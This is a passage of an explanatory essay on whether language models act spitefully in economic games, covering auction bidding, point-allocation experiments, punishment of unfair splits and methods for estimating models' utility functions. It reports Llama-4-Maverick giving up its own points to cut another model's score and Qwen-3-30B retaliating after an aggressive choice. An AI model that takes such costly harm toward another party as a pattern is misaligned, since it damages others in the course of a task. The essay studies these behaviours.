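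The models in both auction studies are also old. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made errors, and note that more capable ones already bid close to their values. If a capable model bids its value after being told to maximise profit, this shows that it can follow the instruction, but it may still be spiteful.

A contest can be even less informative about what the players want. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game where each side divides its forces among several battlefields. The usual version is constant-sum, so spite doesn't change the best strategy, and losing is a sign of poor play whatever the loser wanted.

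### Would a model give up points to hurt another?

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models a more direct opportunity to be spiteful. Each model chose one of four ways to allocate points to itself and another model. It could revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after being told which option the other model had supposedly chosen. The table below shows one set of options. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the spite weights for which each option is best.

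| Option | Own points | Other's points | Best if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | Above 3/4 |

Choosing option B doesn't separate the motives, because a model that only likes to finish ahead would also choose it if it valued finishing ahead at more than 1 point. Choosing C or D is more informative, because such a model would already be ahead with B and would have no reason to give up more points.

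Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept to B. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that greatly lowered the other model's score, even when they lowered its own. In another version of the game, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the other's score, but only after learning that the other had made an aggressive choice. That looks more like retaliation than constant spite.

Even Llama-4-Maverick's choices can be explained without spite. The prompt described a 100-point evaluation and identified the leader, so a model that interpreted its task as winning by as much as possible would choose D. One could test this by offering the same points without the scoreboard. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' scores are also hard to interpret, because their measure of self-interest rises as a model takes fewer points for itself.

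Costly harm can have other motives too. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each faced a player who had given another player $12, when an equal split would have been $15. Both models paid $5 to punish the player who made the split, and both cited fairness as the reason. Their stated reasons may not be the real ones, but even in a person, the choice alone would not establish spite.

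### Inferring a language model's utility

Economists have started to estimate utility functions for language models much as they do for people. Cook and colleagues asked models to divide money between themselves and another party. Most chose nearly equal splits, which implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show. When the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates that every model tested is averse to risk, to varying degrees.

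An inferred preference may also have little influence outside the task that revealed it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) finds that models' preferences between entities reliably predicted the advice they gave. But only two models answered questions slightly more accurately when doing so favoured an entity they preferred. One did the opposite, two showed no clear pattern, and none showed an effect on more complex tasks.

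Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate motives and mistakes together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games about shared resources and common dangers, with 500 scenarios per game. The other player was a simple program whose rule was stated in the prompt, which largely removes the problem of not knowing what the model believes about its rival.

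The formula weights the model's own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. A second set of parameters covers mistakes: logit-style noise, occasional random choices, short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds, and a tendency to repeat the last action. Estimating both sets together predicted new choices better than assuming the models planned optimally.

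When the models weren't told what to value, they gave the other player's payoff a weight close to zero in every game, although in separate one-off choices they had weighted it about as heavily as their own. The formula doesn't allow weights below zero, so an estimate near zero could come from either a selfish model or a spiteful one. The inequality term doesn't solve this, because a spiteful player wants to close the gap when it is behind and widen it when it is ahead, and the formula treats both gaps alike.

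The formula also has no term for winning, and its list of mistakes omits false beliefs about payoffs. A model that misread the rules in the same way every time could therefore appear to have unusual preferences. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, and that wrong expectations about less predictable partners could end up in the estimated preferences.

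They checked the method in a way that is impossible with people, by instructing the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities and comparing the estimates with the instructions. The estimated weight on the other's payoff averaged 0.05 for models told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for those told to care only about the other's. None of the instructions asked for constant spite.

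The same kind of check could cover the possible motives of an overbidder. An experimenter could tell some models to dislike a rival's profit, others to enjoy winning, and others that their values are higher than they are, then test whether a learner given only their bids and true values can tell them apart. If they all bid (2v + 100)/3 in the ordinary second-price auction, the learner would fail there, and the experimenter could look for other tasks that let it succeed. Success would still not show what a model wants when nobody has told it what to want.
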